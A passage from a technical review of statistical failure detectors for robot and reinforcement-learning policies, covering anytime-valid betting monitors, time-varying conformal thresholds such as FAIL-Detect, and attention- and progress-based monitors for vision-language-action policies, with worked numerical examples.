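PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. For constantly scaled movements, it had an AUROC of 0.927 and still took 297 steps to raise the alarm. Scores for faulty runs were higher than scores for clean runs at the same step but rarely exceeded the highest clean score. A detector that summarised recent readings with simple statistics had a lower average AUROC, 0.839, but an average delay of 49 steps.

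CUSUM came last with an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and was not the best detector even for the gradual fault. This is weak evidence about the likelihood-ratio version, because the benchmark's CUSUM adds up how far a residual exceeds its clean mean, minus a fixed allowance. That sum is proportional to Page's likelihood-ratio sum only if the residual is normal with constant variance and the fault raises its mean by twice the allowance.

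### Clean scores that drift

These AUROC values compare each score after the fault with the score of a clean episode at the same step. The researchers chose this comparison because clean scores change during an episode. For example, a spacecraft in free fall is easier to predict than one touching the ground. To measure the effect, they labelled the late steps of clean episodes as faulty. One detector, which tracks how fast nearby trajectories diverge, separated these late steps from the early ones with an AUROC of 0.812, although there was no fault. On faulty episodes, its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when scores after the fault were compared with clean scores at the same steps.

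The same drift makes a constant alarm threshold unreliable. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 in the first half of the episode and 1 in the second. A threshold of 2.34 gives false alarms at 5% of all steps, but at 1% of the early steps and 9% of the late ones. The operator gets too many alarms late in the episode and misses small faults early on.

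CUSUM makes the problem worse because it adds up a persistent bias. In the harder gripper example, S tends to rise whenever the mean reading exceeds 0.5, so a normal phase with a mean of 0.6 would push S towards the threshold and eventually cause a false alarm. The background therefore has to describe the readings expected in the current phase of the episode.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) builds such a correction into a detector called ACTI. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods and measures how many standard deviations it lies from its mean, using the mean and standard deviation of clean episodes at that timestep.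 It then averages these distances over the last 20 steps. Both networks learn only from clean data, so the difference is not a likelihood ratio between a background and an alternative. Ville's inequality therefore doesn't apply, and the threshold has to be set from clean episodes.

The study uses ten policies in each of six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simple version of the video game Breakout. For each policy, it uses 30 clean episodes to train the detectors, 20 to estimate the clean profile at each timestep, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing. The researchers chose the strength of each fault from its effect on the trajectory, without looking at any detector's results. The main comparison uses the four faults that passed this selection in every environment: noise, zeroed readings, shifted readings and the stuck actuator.

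| Detector | AUROC at equal timesteps | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| CUSUM on standardised states | 0.740 | 182.5 |

ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. The second network did not contribute to this advantage. A version with only the forward prediction had an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from the full version's and raised the alarm 2.2 steps earlier. The researchers recommend this simpler version.

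For medium-strength faults, correcting for the timestep shortened the delay by 16 steps compared with using one clean mean and standard deviation for the whole episode, but raised AUROC by only 0.009. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps of delay.

The reported false-alarm rate of 5% is again a rate per step. For nearly all detectors, the threshold was the 95th percentile of clean scores from all timesteps, so a clean episode of 1,000 steps has about 50 alarm steps on average. Mittag and colleagues don't report how many clean episodes contain at least one alarm. The share could be as low as 5% if the alarms fill a few episodes completely, or close to 100% if they are spread across episodes.

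This also makes the short delays hard to interpret. If alarms were independent, a detector that ignored the fault would still raise one by chance after about 20 steps. Averaging scores makes chance alarms cluster, so the wait would usually be longer, but some of the apparent detections may be false alarms that happened to follow the fault. DEXTER+C instead took its threshold from the maximum value in each clean episode. It needed 132 steps on average, compared with 46 for DEXTER, which it extends. Part of the difference may come from the cumulative sum that DEXTER+C adds, but a lower false-alarm rate per episode also requires a higher threshold.

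Correcting by timestep works only if episodes progress at the same pace. If one robot reaches the cup at step 20 and another at step 35, the timesteps in between mix scores from reaching and grasping. This increases the clean standard deviation and makes the detector less sensitive. Time-varying thresholds, such as the conformal ones in FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robot policies, have the same problem.

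## Monitoring a Markov model: when the background is only approximately known

An engineer estimates the background from a finite number of recordings, so its probabilities are always slightly wrong. A sensitive enough test will eventually detect that error and reject the background on normal data. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing a single learned model is uninformative, because we already know it is almost certainly wrong. The paper tests a set of models instead.

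### What a small error costs

In the gripper example with the weaker slip, the background mean is 0, the alternative mean is 0.283 and the terminal threshold is 1.29. If the force sensor reads slightly high, normal readings might really have a mean of 0.1 standard deviations. The figures below for this case are this report's own arithmetic, like the earlier gripper figures.

Each normal reading now adds 0.028 more to ℓ than the model predicts. Over 50 steps this raises the mean of ℓ from −2 to −0.59, while its standard deviation stays at 2. The false-rejection rate becomes

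1 − Φ((1.29 + 0.59)/2) = 1 − Φ(0.94) = 0.17,

instead of 5%. An equal error in the other direction would have lowered the rate to 0.9%.

The error also breaks the property behind Ville's inequality. When ℓ is normally distributed with mean m and variance V, the likelihood ratio has mean e^(m + V/2). With the correct background this is e^(−2+2) = 1, but here it is e^(−0.59+2), or about 4.1. The mean grows by a factor of 1.029 at every step, so it is further from 1 in longer episodes. If we treat ℓ as a continuous curve, it reaches Ville's threshold of 3.00 in 8.4% of normal episodes instead of at most 5%. Without a fixed horizon, it reaches the threshold in 42% of them.

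The false-alarm probability stays below 100% because ℓ still falls by 0.012 per step on average. If the error exceeded 0.141, half the distance between the two means, ℓ would rise on average on normal data and a false alarm would eventually be certain. A test that learns its alternative from the data can detect even smaller errors. Once it had found the true mean of 0.1, its log-likelihood ratio would rise by an average of 0.005 per reading and reach log 20 after about 600 readings, or 12 normal episodes.

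### Simulated and real calibration data

Simulating episodes from the model cannot reveal the error. The simulated readings have mean 0, so 5% of the simulated episodes end above 1.29 and the threshold looks correct. More simulations only estimate the wrong quantile more precisely. LRT-Diffusion avoids this because its sampler defines the background, so the chains it simulates are drawn from the true background.

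Calibrating the threshold on fresh episodes from the real gripper does correct the false rejection rate. The 95% quantile of ℓ over these episodes is −0.59 + 1.645 × 2 = 2.70, and a terminal test with this threshold falsely rejects 5% of normal episodes, even though the model behind ℓ is still wrong. The power drops from 0.64 to 0.36 if slipping readings still have a mean of 0.283, because normal and slipping episodes overlap more than the model implied. A better model wouldn't recover that loss, since ℓ depends only on the sum of the readings in this example and already ranks episodes exactly as the correct likelihood ratio would. With more complicated models, an error can also make the ranking worse, and calibration can't fix that.

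The new threshold is valid only while the gripper behaves as it did during calibration. If the sensor's offset grows by another 0.1, the false-rejection rate returns to 17%.

### A set of models as the background

Instead of recalibrating, one can include the uncertainty about the background in the null hypothesis. The null is then composite, meaning it contains many distributions, and the test must keep its false-alarm rate at or below α whichever of them is true.

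Kurečka and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and actions. For each combination of state and action, such a model gives a probability distribution over the next state. They replace each distribution with a set of plausible distributions, usually by giving every probability a lower and an upper bound. The trajectory under test is the sequence of states and actions in the environment. It counts as normal if, at every step, the true distribution of the next state lies in the set for the current state and action. The true distribution may vary within that set from one visit to the next, and may depend on the whole history.

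The bounds can be estimated from observed counts. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses, so one might conclude that its probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.5. They point out that most existing procedures collect data, compute confidence intervals, and collect more data if the intervals are too wide, using the full error allowance each time. Like other forms of repeated checking, this invalidates the stated confidence. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability, however long sampling continues.

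Even a correctly constructed set may not contain the true probabilities. If it contains them with 95% confidence and the monitor uses new data with α = 0.05, the overall false-alarm probability is at most 10%, the sum of the two error bounds.

### A ratio that is valid for the whole set

Kurečka and colleagues describe the test as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it assigns a factor to every possible next state, then multiplies its wealth by the factor for the state that occurs. A bet is fair if its expected factor is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. If every bet is fair, expected wealth never rises while the environment is normal, so Ville's inequality still applies and the monitor can raise its alarm at a wealth of 1/α.

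The paper's example is an agent on a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. In reality, wind raises the probability of success to 0.95. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair under the model, because its expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the logarithm of wealth rises by about 0.045 per attempted move on average, so wealth reaches 20 after about 67 attempts.

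A likelihood ratio does slightly better. Let q be the alternative distribution for the next state, and let p* be the distribution in the set with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from it. Then q/p* is a fair bet for the entire set. To see this, mix p* with a small share ε of any other distribution p in the set. The set is convex, so it also contains the mixture, whose divergence cannot be smaller than that of p*. As ε increases from zero, the divergence changes at the rate

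1 − Σₓ p(x) · q(x)/p*(x),

which therefore cannot be negative. The sum is the expected factor under p, so it is at most 1.

For the move to the right, q gives success a probability of 0.95, and the nearest value in the set is 0.85. The factors are 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 for a success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.333 for a slip, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 59 steps. Testing against the single value 0.75 would take only about 21 steps. But if the true probability were 0.85, which the engineer regards as normal, the likelihood ratio in that test would have an expected factor of 1.107 per step, and the test would lose its guarantee.

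The loss of power can be much larger in a short episode. If we let the gripper's background mean be anything up to 0.1, the background nearest the alternative has mean 0.1. The test with Ville's threshold then detects about 8% of slipping episodes within 50 steps, compared with 43% when the mean is known to be 0. A set that is too wide can also make a real change impossible to detect reliably. For example, a wind half as strong would move the success probability only to 0.85, and no test that is valid for the set could reliably detect that.

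Kurečka and colleagues prove that likelihood ratios of this form are sufficient when each set is defined by finitely many linear constraints, such as interval bounds. For any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later on every trajectory possible under the model. For every fair bet, there is a ratio q/p* that pays at least as much in every state. The first result can fail for composite nulls in general. Neither result shows how to choose q, which the monitor has to learn because nobody knows in advance how the environment will differ from the model.

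### Learning the alternative

How fast a monitor learns depends on how it pools evidence from different parts of the environment. In a version of the line with 13 cells, the agent chooses to move left 90% of the time. With the wind against it, that move succeeds with probability 0.55, while the model allows 0.65 to 0.85. The alarm times at α = 0.05 were:

| Information behind the bets | Steps with the best fixed setting | Steps while learning |
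|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Separate estimates for every cell | – | 2,100 |
| Only the model's predicted probabilities | 650 | 1,200 |
| Predicted probabilities and cell coordinates | 175 | 350 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to learn the effect of the same wind separately in every cell. The monitor that uses only predicted probabilities learns faster, but it doesn't distinguish moves to the left from moves to the right. It fails entirely if the agent chooses both directions equally often, because slips then occur in 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left, which averages to the 25% that the model predicts. A monitor that uses the coordinates can learn directly that the agent ends up farther to the right than the model predicts.

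Kurečka and colleagues describe each possible next state x by a list of d features φₓ, such as its predicted probability and its coordinates, and set q(x) proportional to e^(φₓ·θ). The parameter θ represents which features raise a state's probability more in the environment than in the model. Before it starts, the monitor draws 300 values of θ at random. It then runs a separate wealth process for each and uses their average. An average of fair processes is fair, and the processes whose θ best predicts the environment soon make up most of the average.

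The paper bounds how much evidence the monitor loses by not knowing the best value θ* in advance. After T steps, its log wealth is at most

‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + d log(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2

below that of θ*, where σ is the standard deviation from which the monitor draws each component of θ, and B is the largest absolute value of any feature. The loss grows only logarithmically with T, while a good θ* gains evidence in proportion to T. As α approaches zero, the alarm time is therefore asymptotically no longer than log(1/α) divided by the evidence that θ* gains per step.

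This guarantee is weak at ordinary values of α. With three features, B = σ = ‖θ*‖ = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound on the loss is about 25, while the threshold log 20 is about 3. The bound also applies to an average over all possible values of θ rather than over 300 of them, though the false-alarm guarantee covers both versions. The result on the 13-cell line is a better guide to the delay in practice, since learning doubled the alarm time there from 175 to 350 steps.

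### Results on 925 cases

The experiments used 18 Markov chains, mostly models of communication protocols and circuits, and five grid environments with wind. For the chains, the researchers left the environment unchanged and distorted the model in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each state. For the grids, they left the wind out of the model. They tested single models and models with interval bounds, and ran 300 trajectories of 10,000 steps in each of 925 cases, with α = 0.05.

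In all 148 cases where the environment matched the model or lay within its bounds, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Detection was compared on the 210,221 trajectories for which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm. The proposed method, using only predicted probabilities as features, missed 5.0% of these. A monitor based on a standard score for probability forecasts missed 15.8%, and the monitor with separate estimates for each state missed 21.5%. The monitor with separate estimates was competitive mainly in small models, where the agent often returns to the same states.

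In the grids, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of trajectories on which the proposed method detected the wind. When both versions raised an alarm, the version with coordinates raised it earlier in 92.4% of comparisons. These environments suit the method unusually well because the wind blows in the same direction everywhere and a single coordinate captures it. Pooling would help less in detecting a fault confined to a few states.

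The null hypothesis restricts only the next state, not the actions. If the policy begins to choose strange actions in an unchanged environment, the null hypothesis still holds, so the monitor isn't expected to raise an alarm. The theory requires only that the predicted quantity take finitely many values, so an engineer could monitor the policy by bounding the action probabilities instead. The experiments don't include this case.

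### Testing a safety condition

Even a set of models requires bounds on every transition probability. A monitor doesn't need these bounds if its null hypothesis concerns a single number computed from the trajectory. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use the value of a barrier certificate. This is a nonnegative function B of the state that is at least 1 outside a chosen safe region. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most B at the starting state, by the same argument as Ville's inequality. When a neural network learns B from data, that condition may be false or may stop holding after deployment.

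The null hypothesis is that this condition holds. After each step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ). It sets λ using earlier changes in B and keeps it between 0 and 1/Bₜ so the factor can't be negative. Under the null, the expected factor is at most 1, so the usual threshold of 1/α applies. The monitor doesn't need transition probabilities or a calibration set.

Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 trajectories from each of 1,000 starting states, using α = 0.05 and the constant threshold. For two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states in one and 79% in the other.

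An alarm means that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict an accident. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47% of trajectories raised an alarm and none left the safe region. A trajectory can also move towards danger without raising an alarm if B behaves as the certificate allows.

The researchers also tested the monitor on π₀.₅, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. They injected six faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand. In the 180 faulty runs, stopping the arm at the first alarm reduced how often it left its permitted workspace from 46% to 11%. In most of the remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

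This result used a threshold that starts low and rises during the episode, which weakens the guarantee. With α = 0.1, the theorem limits false alarms to 27% of episodes rather than 10%. A constant threshold restores the 10% limit, but with it the arm left the workspace in 22% of the faulty runs. Stopping didn't help the robot complete its task with either threshold, since it completed about 6% of the faulty runs with the monitor and 7% without it.

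### Testing a limit on the error rate

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's expected loss stays at or below a limit ε. The loss can take any value from 0 to 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The data distribution may change in any way at any time, but only changes that push the expected loss above ε violate the null hypothesis.

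The wealth factor after a loss z is 1 + λ(z − ε). With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies wealth by 2.8 and a correct decision by 0.8. These are the likelihood ratios for an error rate of 28% against one of 10%, since 0.28/0.10 = 2.8 and 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The null includes every error rate up to 10%, and the test compares the alternative with the nearest of these, 10%, just as q/p* compares q with the nearest model in a set of Markov models.

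Timans and colleagues tried the method on a stream of images with a growing share of outliers, on satellite images from successive years, and on data from a naval turbine as it wore out. They set both ε and the permitted false-alarm probability to 0.1. Raising the alarm when the running average of the losses exceeded ε gave fast detection but also false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms under control but reacted later, and the product of factors was the fastest of them. As with ℓ before a late slip, a long normal period delays the alarm. The researchers shortened the delay by using only recent observations, but warn that this makes false alarms more likely. Ville's inequality does not cover a product that drops its early factors.

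The method can be used only where the loss is known after every decision. For the robot arm, the loss could be 1 whenever an episode ends with a dropped cup. If the drop rate rose from 10% to 30%, the test with λ = 2 would need about 15 episodes to reach a wealth of 10, and the arm would drop four or five cups during those episodes.

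## FAIL-Detect: calibrated thresholds for robot policies without an alternative model

A team that trains a robot by imitation usually records only people doing the task well, so it has no failure data from which to estimate an alternative model q, and without q it cannot compute a likelihood ratio. Collecting a few failures helps only a little, because failures vary so much. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show six ways a single policy fails to put a square nut on a peg, from dropping the nut early to leaving it slightly tilted.

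FAIL-Detect computes a score at each step that tends to be high in unfamiliar situations. It sets the threshold from successful rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy that finished the task. The trajectory under test is the sequence of scores in one rollout, and the background is the distribution of such sequences over successful rollouts. A false alarm therefore stops a robot that would have finished its task.

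### One score per decision

At each decision, the policy receives an observation, made up of image features and the robot's own state, and plans a short sequence of actions. It executes the first few and then plans again. FAIL-Detect computes a score from the latest observations, the planned actions or both. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores:

- Two density-based scores, lopO and logpZO, use a flow model, a network that gradually turns observations into Gaussian noise.
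- RND trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on the demonstrations and uses its error as the score. CFM measures how strongly the flow model's paths curve.
- NatPN and DER estimate how uncertain a model is because it lacks relevant data.
- Three scores need no new network. SPARC measures how smooth the planned actions are, PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of training observations, and STAC compares successive plans where they overlap in time.

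lopO is the background-only alarm from the start of this subject, which flags observations with a low density. Its calculation also includes an integral that is hard to estimate for observations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. logpZO avoids the integral. Its network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from points on the line between an observation O and a noise sample Z. For a new observation, the score is

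‖Ẑ‖², where Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).

The idea is that familiar observations lead to ordinary noise, and unfamiliar ones to values far from zero.

This one-step formula doesn't really measure a density. At the start of the line, the network's input contains O but no information about Z. If training draws the noise independently of the observation, the best prediction of Z − O is −O, which makes Ẑ zero for every familiar observation. A high score then means the network predicts badly for that observation, much as in RND. The threshold is still valid because its calibration makes no assumption about what the score measures.

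### From scores to a band

Scores in successful rollouts rise and fall with the phase of the task, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies over time. It adapts a method for building prediction bands around whole curves, known as functional conformal prediction:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two parts, A and B.
2. At each step t, compute the mean score μₜ over part A.
3. Choose a scale sₜ, which is either constant or equal to the largest distance from μₜ among the less extreme rollouts in part A.
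4. For each rollout j in part B, compute the largest normalised excess, Dⱼ = maxₜ (scoreⱼ,ₜ − μₜ)/sₜ.
5. Let h be the (1−α) quantile of these values, and raise the alarm when a new score exceeds ηₜ = μₜ + h·sₜ.

Suppose the score has mean 4 and scale 1 while the arm reaches for the cup, and mean 9 and scale 3 while it grasps. If h = 2, the thresholds are 6 and 15, so a score of 12 triggers an alarm during the reach but not during the grasp.

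The paper's appendix gives the excess as mean minus score, which measures how far a score falls below normal. An alarm for high scores needs score minus mean, as in step 4. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the absolute difference, which is also safe but can let rollouts with unusually low scores raise the threshold for high ones.

### Why exchangeability is enough

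A new rollout crosses the band at some step exactly when its largest excess, D_new, is greater than h. This reduces all the checks during a rollout to one comparison, so α applies to whole rollouts, as it did for the running maximum in the gripper example.

The guarantee requires the calibration rollouts in part B and the new successful rollout to be exchangeable, which means that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. D_new is then equally likely to take any rank among the n calibration values, the only condition that the ranking rule of Ding and colleagues requires. Here the rule sets h to the excess at rank (1−α)(n+1), rounded up. Steps within a rollout may depend on one another in any way. A poor choice of mean curve or scale reduces power but doesn't affect the guarantee, because both are fixed before part B is used.

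The guarantee is again an average over possible calibration sets, because the ranking argument assumes that the calibration rollouts are random too. The team has only one set, which may be an unlucky one. E-valuator's binomial rule guards against this but requires more successful rollouts.

Retraining the policy, moving the camera or changing the mix of starting positions can also break exchangeability. Rolland and colleagues calibrate on expert demonstrations, so even an exact guarantee would apply to new demonstrations. It would cover the policy's own successful runs only if their scores had the same distribution.

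### Thirty calibration rollouts

Suppose part B contains 30 rollouts and α = 0.05. The plain 95% quantile is the smallest value with at least 95% of the sample at or below it. Since 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, this is the 29th smallest value. The corrected rule rounds 0.95 × 31 = 29.45 up to 30 and takes the 30th smallest value, which is the largest.

| Rule | Rank of h | Average false-alarm rate | Calibration sets with a true rate above 5% |
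|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 29th of 30 | 6.5% | 55% |
| Corrected order statistic | 30th of 30 | 3.2% | 21% |

The plain quantile gives an average false-alarm rate above the 5% target, and software that interpolates between the 28th and 29th values raises it further. The corrected rule keeps the average within the target, but about one calibration set in five still gives a true rate above 5%. With fewer than 19 rollouts, the corrected rank exceeds the number of rollouts, so the rule has no finite threshold.

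Xu and colleagues describe h as the plain quantile. In simulation this hardly matters for their flow-matching policies, which had 523 to 693 rollouts in part B. On physical robots, part B contained only 12 to 23 rollouts, and five of the eight calibrations had fewer than 19. With 12 rollouts, even setting h to the largest excess gives an average false-alarm rate of 7.7%. The small samples also meant that α had little effect on the threshold, and the paper notes that small values of α all led to the same one.

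Rolland and colleagues also use the plain quantile, with a few tens of demonstrations in part B. They write that the difference from the corrected order statistic is "not negligible" at this size and that the nominal level is only indicative. Their band flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps at α = 0.05 and 10% to 15% at α = 0.99. These are rates per step, whereas α applies to whole rollouts, so the gap between them is not the mismatch with the nominal level that they take it to be. A band that 99% of normal rollouts cross at least once can leave most of their steps unflagged. The paper's main comparison of calibrated detectors averages over α from 0.80 to 0.95, levels at which an operator should expect an alarm in most normal rollouts.

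### What FAIL-Detect detected

The simulated tasks come from the Robomimic benchmark. One arm puts a nut on a peg (Square), moves a can (Can) or assembles a frame from several parts (Toolhang), and two arms pass a hammer between them (Transport). Xu and colleagues tested diffusion policies and flow-matching policies, which also generate actions from noise but usually in fewer steps. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through the rollout. A physical two-armed robot had to fold a towel and clean up a spill. Its unfamiliar conditions included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, a towel of a new colour, and a person who pulled the towel out of place after the first fold.

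With α = 0.05, the best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. If the false-alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the monitor caught 57% of failures. Even that is optimistic for a new task, because the best score in each setting was chosen after the results were known. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the physical robot.

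The researchers applied the time-varying band to STAC, which normally uses a constant threshold, to isolate the band's effect. The table gives mean detection times in steps, without the camera shift.

| Task | Length of a successful rollout | Constant threshold | Time-varying band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Transport | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Toolhang | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Can | 116 | 384 | 306 |

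The constant threshold raised alarms long after a successful rollout would have ended. The band was faster in all eight settings, including those with the camera shift, but it improved the paper's weighted accuracy in only five of the eight. For Transport with the shifted camera, replacing the constant threshold with the band reduced detection time from 638 to 241 steps but also lowered weighted accuracy from 0.72 to 0.46. The paper defines detection time over all test rollouts, so early false alarms can also shorten it.

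logpZO also suits a control loop better than STAC. It took at most 0.04 seconds per decision on the two tasks the researchers timed, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which samples 256 plans each time. The researchers left STAC out of the physical experiments for this reason.

### When the conditions change

A band calibrated under normal conditions worked well in simulation after the camera shift. It often failed on the physical robot. With the changed towels, some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout because the robot moved more slowly and less smoothly. Xu and colleagues suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. That may be sensible for a robot near people, but it redefines a false alarm after the fact.

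The paper's other remedy is to calibrate a separate band on successful rollouts from the new conditions. This restores exchangeability, but it requires new rollouts in every setting, and the policy must succeed often enough there to supply them. With this remedy, part B had 13 rollouts in the towel-folding task with the crumpled towel.

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks, make the problem harder. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates a one-sided, time-varying band on successes from training tasks and tests it on unseen tasks. The ranking argument gives no guarantee for unseen tasks, because their scores need not be exchangeable with those from the training tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses such shifts by changing the training and calibration data. Its detector learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, so it drops the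 assumption that only successes are available.

### Better scores under the same kind of threshold

Calibration limits false alarms for any score, but it can't make an uninformative score detect failures. Rolland and colleagues recorded tasks in which a robot may move normally and still put an object in the wrong place. Their score, TPC, tracks the objects, measures how far their paths are from the demonstrated ones, and checks whether pairs of objects move together as usual. On the grocery-sorting task from the existing BotFails dataset, TPC distinguished failed steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.942, while logpZO's AUROC was 0.513, about the same as guessing. Averaged over the four BotFails tasks, the AUROC was 0.891 for TPC and 0.669 for logpZO.

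*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors VLA policies using their attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image influence the next action. It measures how much attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on other objects and on the gripper, and compares how these shares change over time with one successful run of the same task. It stretches or compresses time to find the best match, so a slow but normal grasp doesn't look like an error, as it can with bands tied to a fixed timestep. Without the stretching, detection for one policy, UniVLA, fell from 96% to 60%.

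The monitor stops the robot after three seconds of continuous deviation. The experiments used simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions, episodes of at most 20 seconds and α = 0.05.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
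| π₀.₅ | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

Darwish and colleagues score each success with a monitor fitted to the rest of the same sample, then set the threshold using the corrected rank. Because each success helps determine the mean and spread used to score the others, they claim no finite-sample guarantee. The low false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the corrected rank leaves between two and five successes above the threshold in samples of these sizes, and almost any score would have produced similar counts. The high detection rates are more informative. A version that calibrates on separate data, which does have the guarantee under exchangeability, detected 76% to 100% of failures on average.

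Most of the undetected failures were near misses, in which the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp or place it. The method is also of little use where the policy never succeeds. None of the four policies completed any of 24 feasible new instructions, so there were no successful runs to use as references.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. A linear formula applied to the activations of π₀.₅ estimates what fraction of the task remains. The score is that estimate minus the fraction that would remain at the same time in a successful run of average length, so it rises when the robot falls behind schedule. In simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught 19% of failures by the middle of the episode and 64% by the end.

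The progress monitor's advantage over logpZO appears mainly on new tasks. When both methods were trained on all six simulated tasks, the AUROC for whole episodes was 0.909 for the progress monitor and 0.904 for logpZO. On tasks left out of training, the AUROCs were 0.900 and 0.634. On a physical arm, with 20 rollouts per task, the AUROCs for individual steps on new tasks were 0.81 and 0.69. For familiar tasks on the physical arm, the paper reports averages of 0.78 and 0.69, but its own values for the six tasks average 0.72 for the progress monitor and 0.76 for logpZO, so the claim that the progress monitor is better on these tasks is doubtful.

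### What the missing alternative costs

Without q, the Neyman–Pearson argument doesn't apply, and no theorem identifies the most powerful score. Ville's threshold of 1/α doesn't apply either, because exponentiating one of these scores doesn't generally produce a process with mean 1 under the background. The band allows checks at every step, but only up to the last one it was calibrated for. Rolland and colleagues keep using the final threshold for longer rollouts, which can raise the false-alarm rate, as in the gripper example.

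The gripper example shows how large the loss of power can be. Suppose the operator knows that normal readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but has no model of slipping. A density-based score for a reading x is then x². To limit false alarms to 5% of 50-step episodes, the alarm must sound only when x is above 3.28 or below −3.28. The weak slip, with a mean of 0.283, triggers an alarm in about 7% of episodes, compared with 57% for the likelihood ratio with its running-maximum threshold.

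But suppose the gripper fails in a way nobody expected, and the mean falls to −3. Each reading now lowers ℓ by 0.89 on average, so the likelihood-ratio test almost certainly won't raise an alarm. The density-based score crosses its threshold at 39% of steps and raises an alarm after 2.6 steps on average.

Adding up evidence over time can recover some of the lost power, depending on what the operator adds up. Summing x² over the episode and testing once at the end would catch only about 11% of the weak slips. Summing the readings and rejecting when the total is unusually far from zero in either direction would catch 52%, close to the best terminal test's 64%. This works because a slip shifts every reading in the same direction. The operator no longer has to know that direction, but still has to assume it stays the same throughout the episode.
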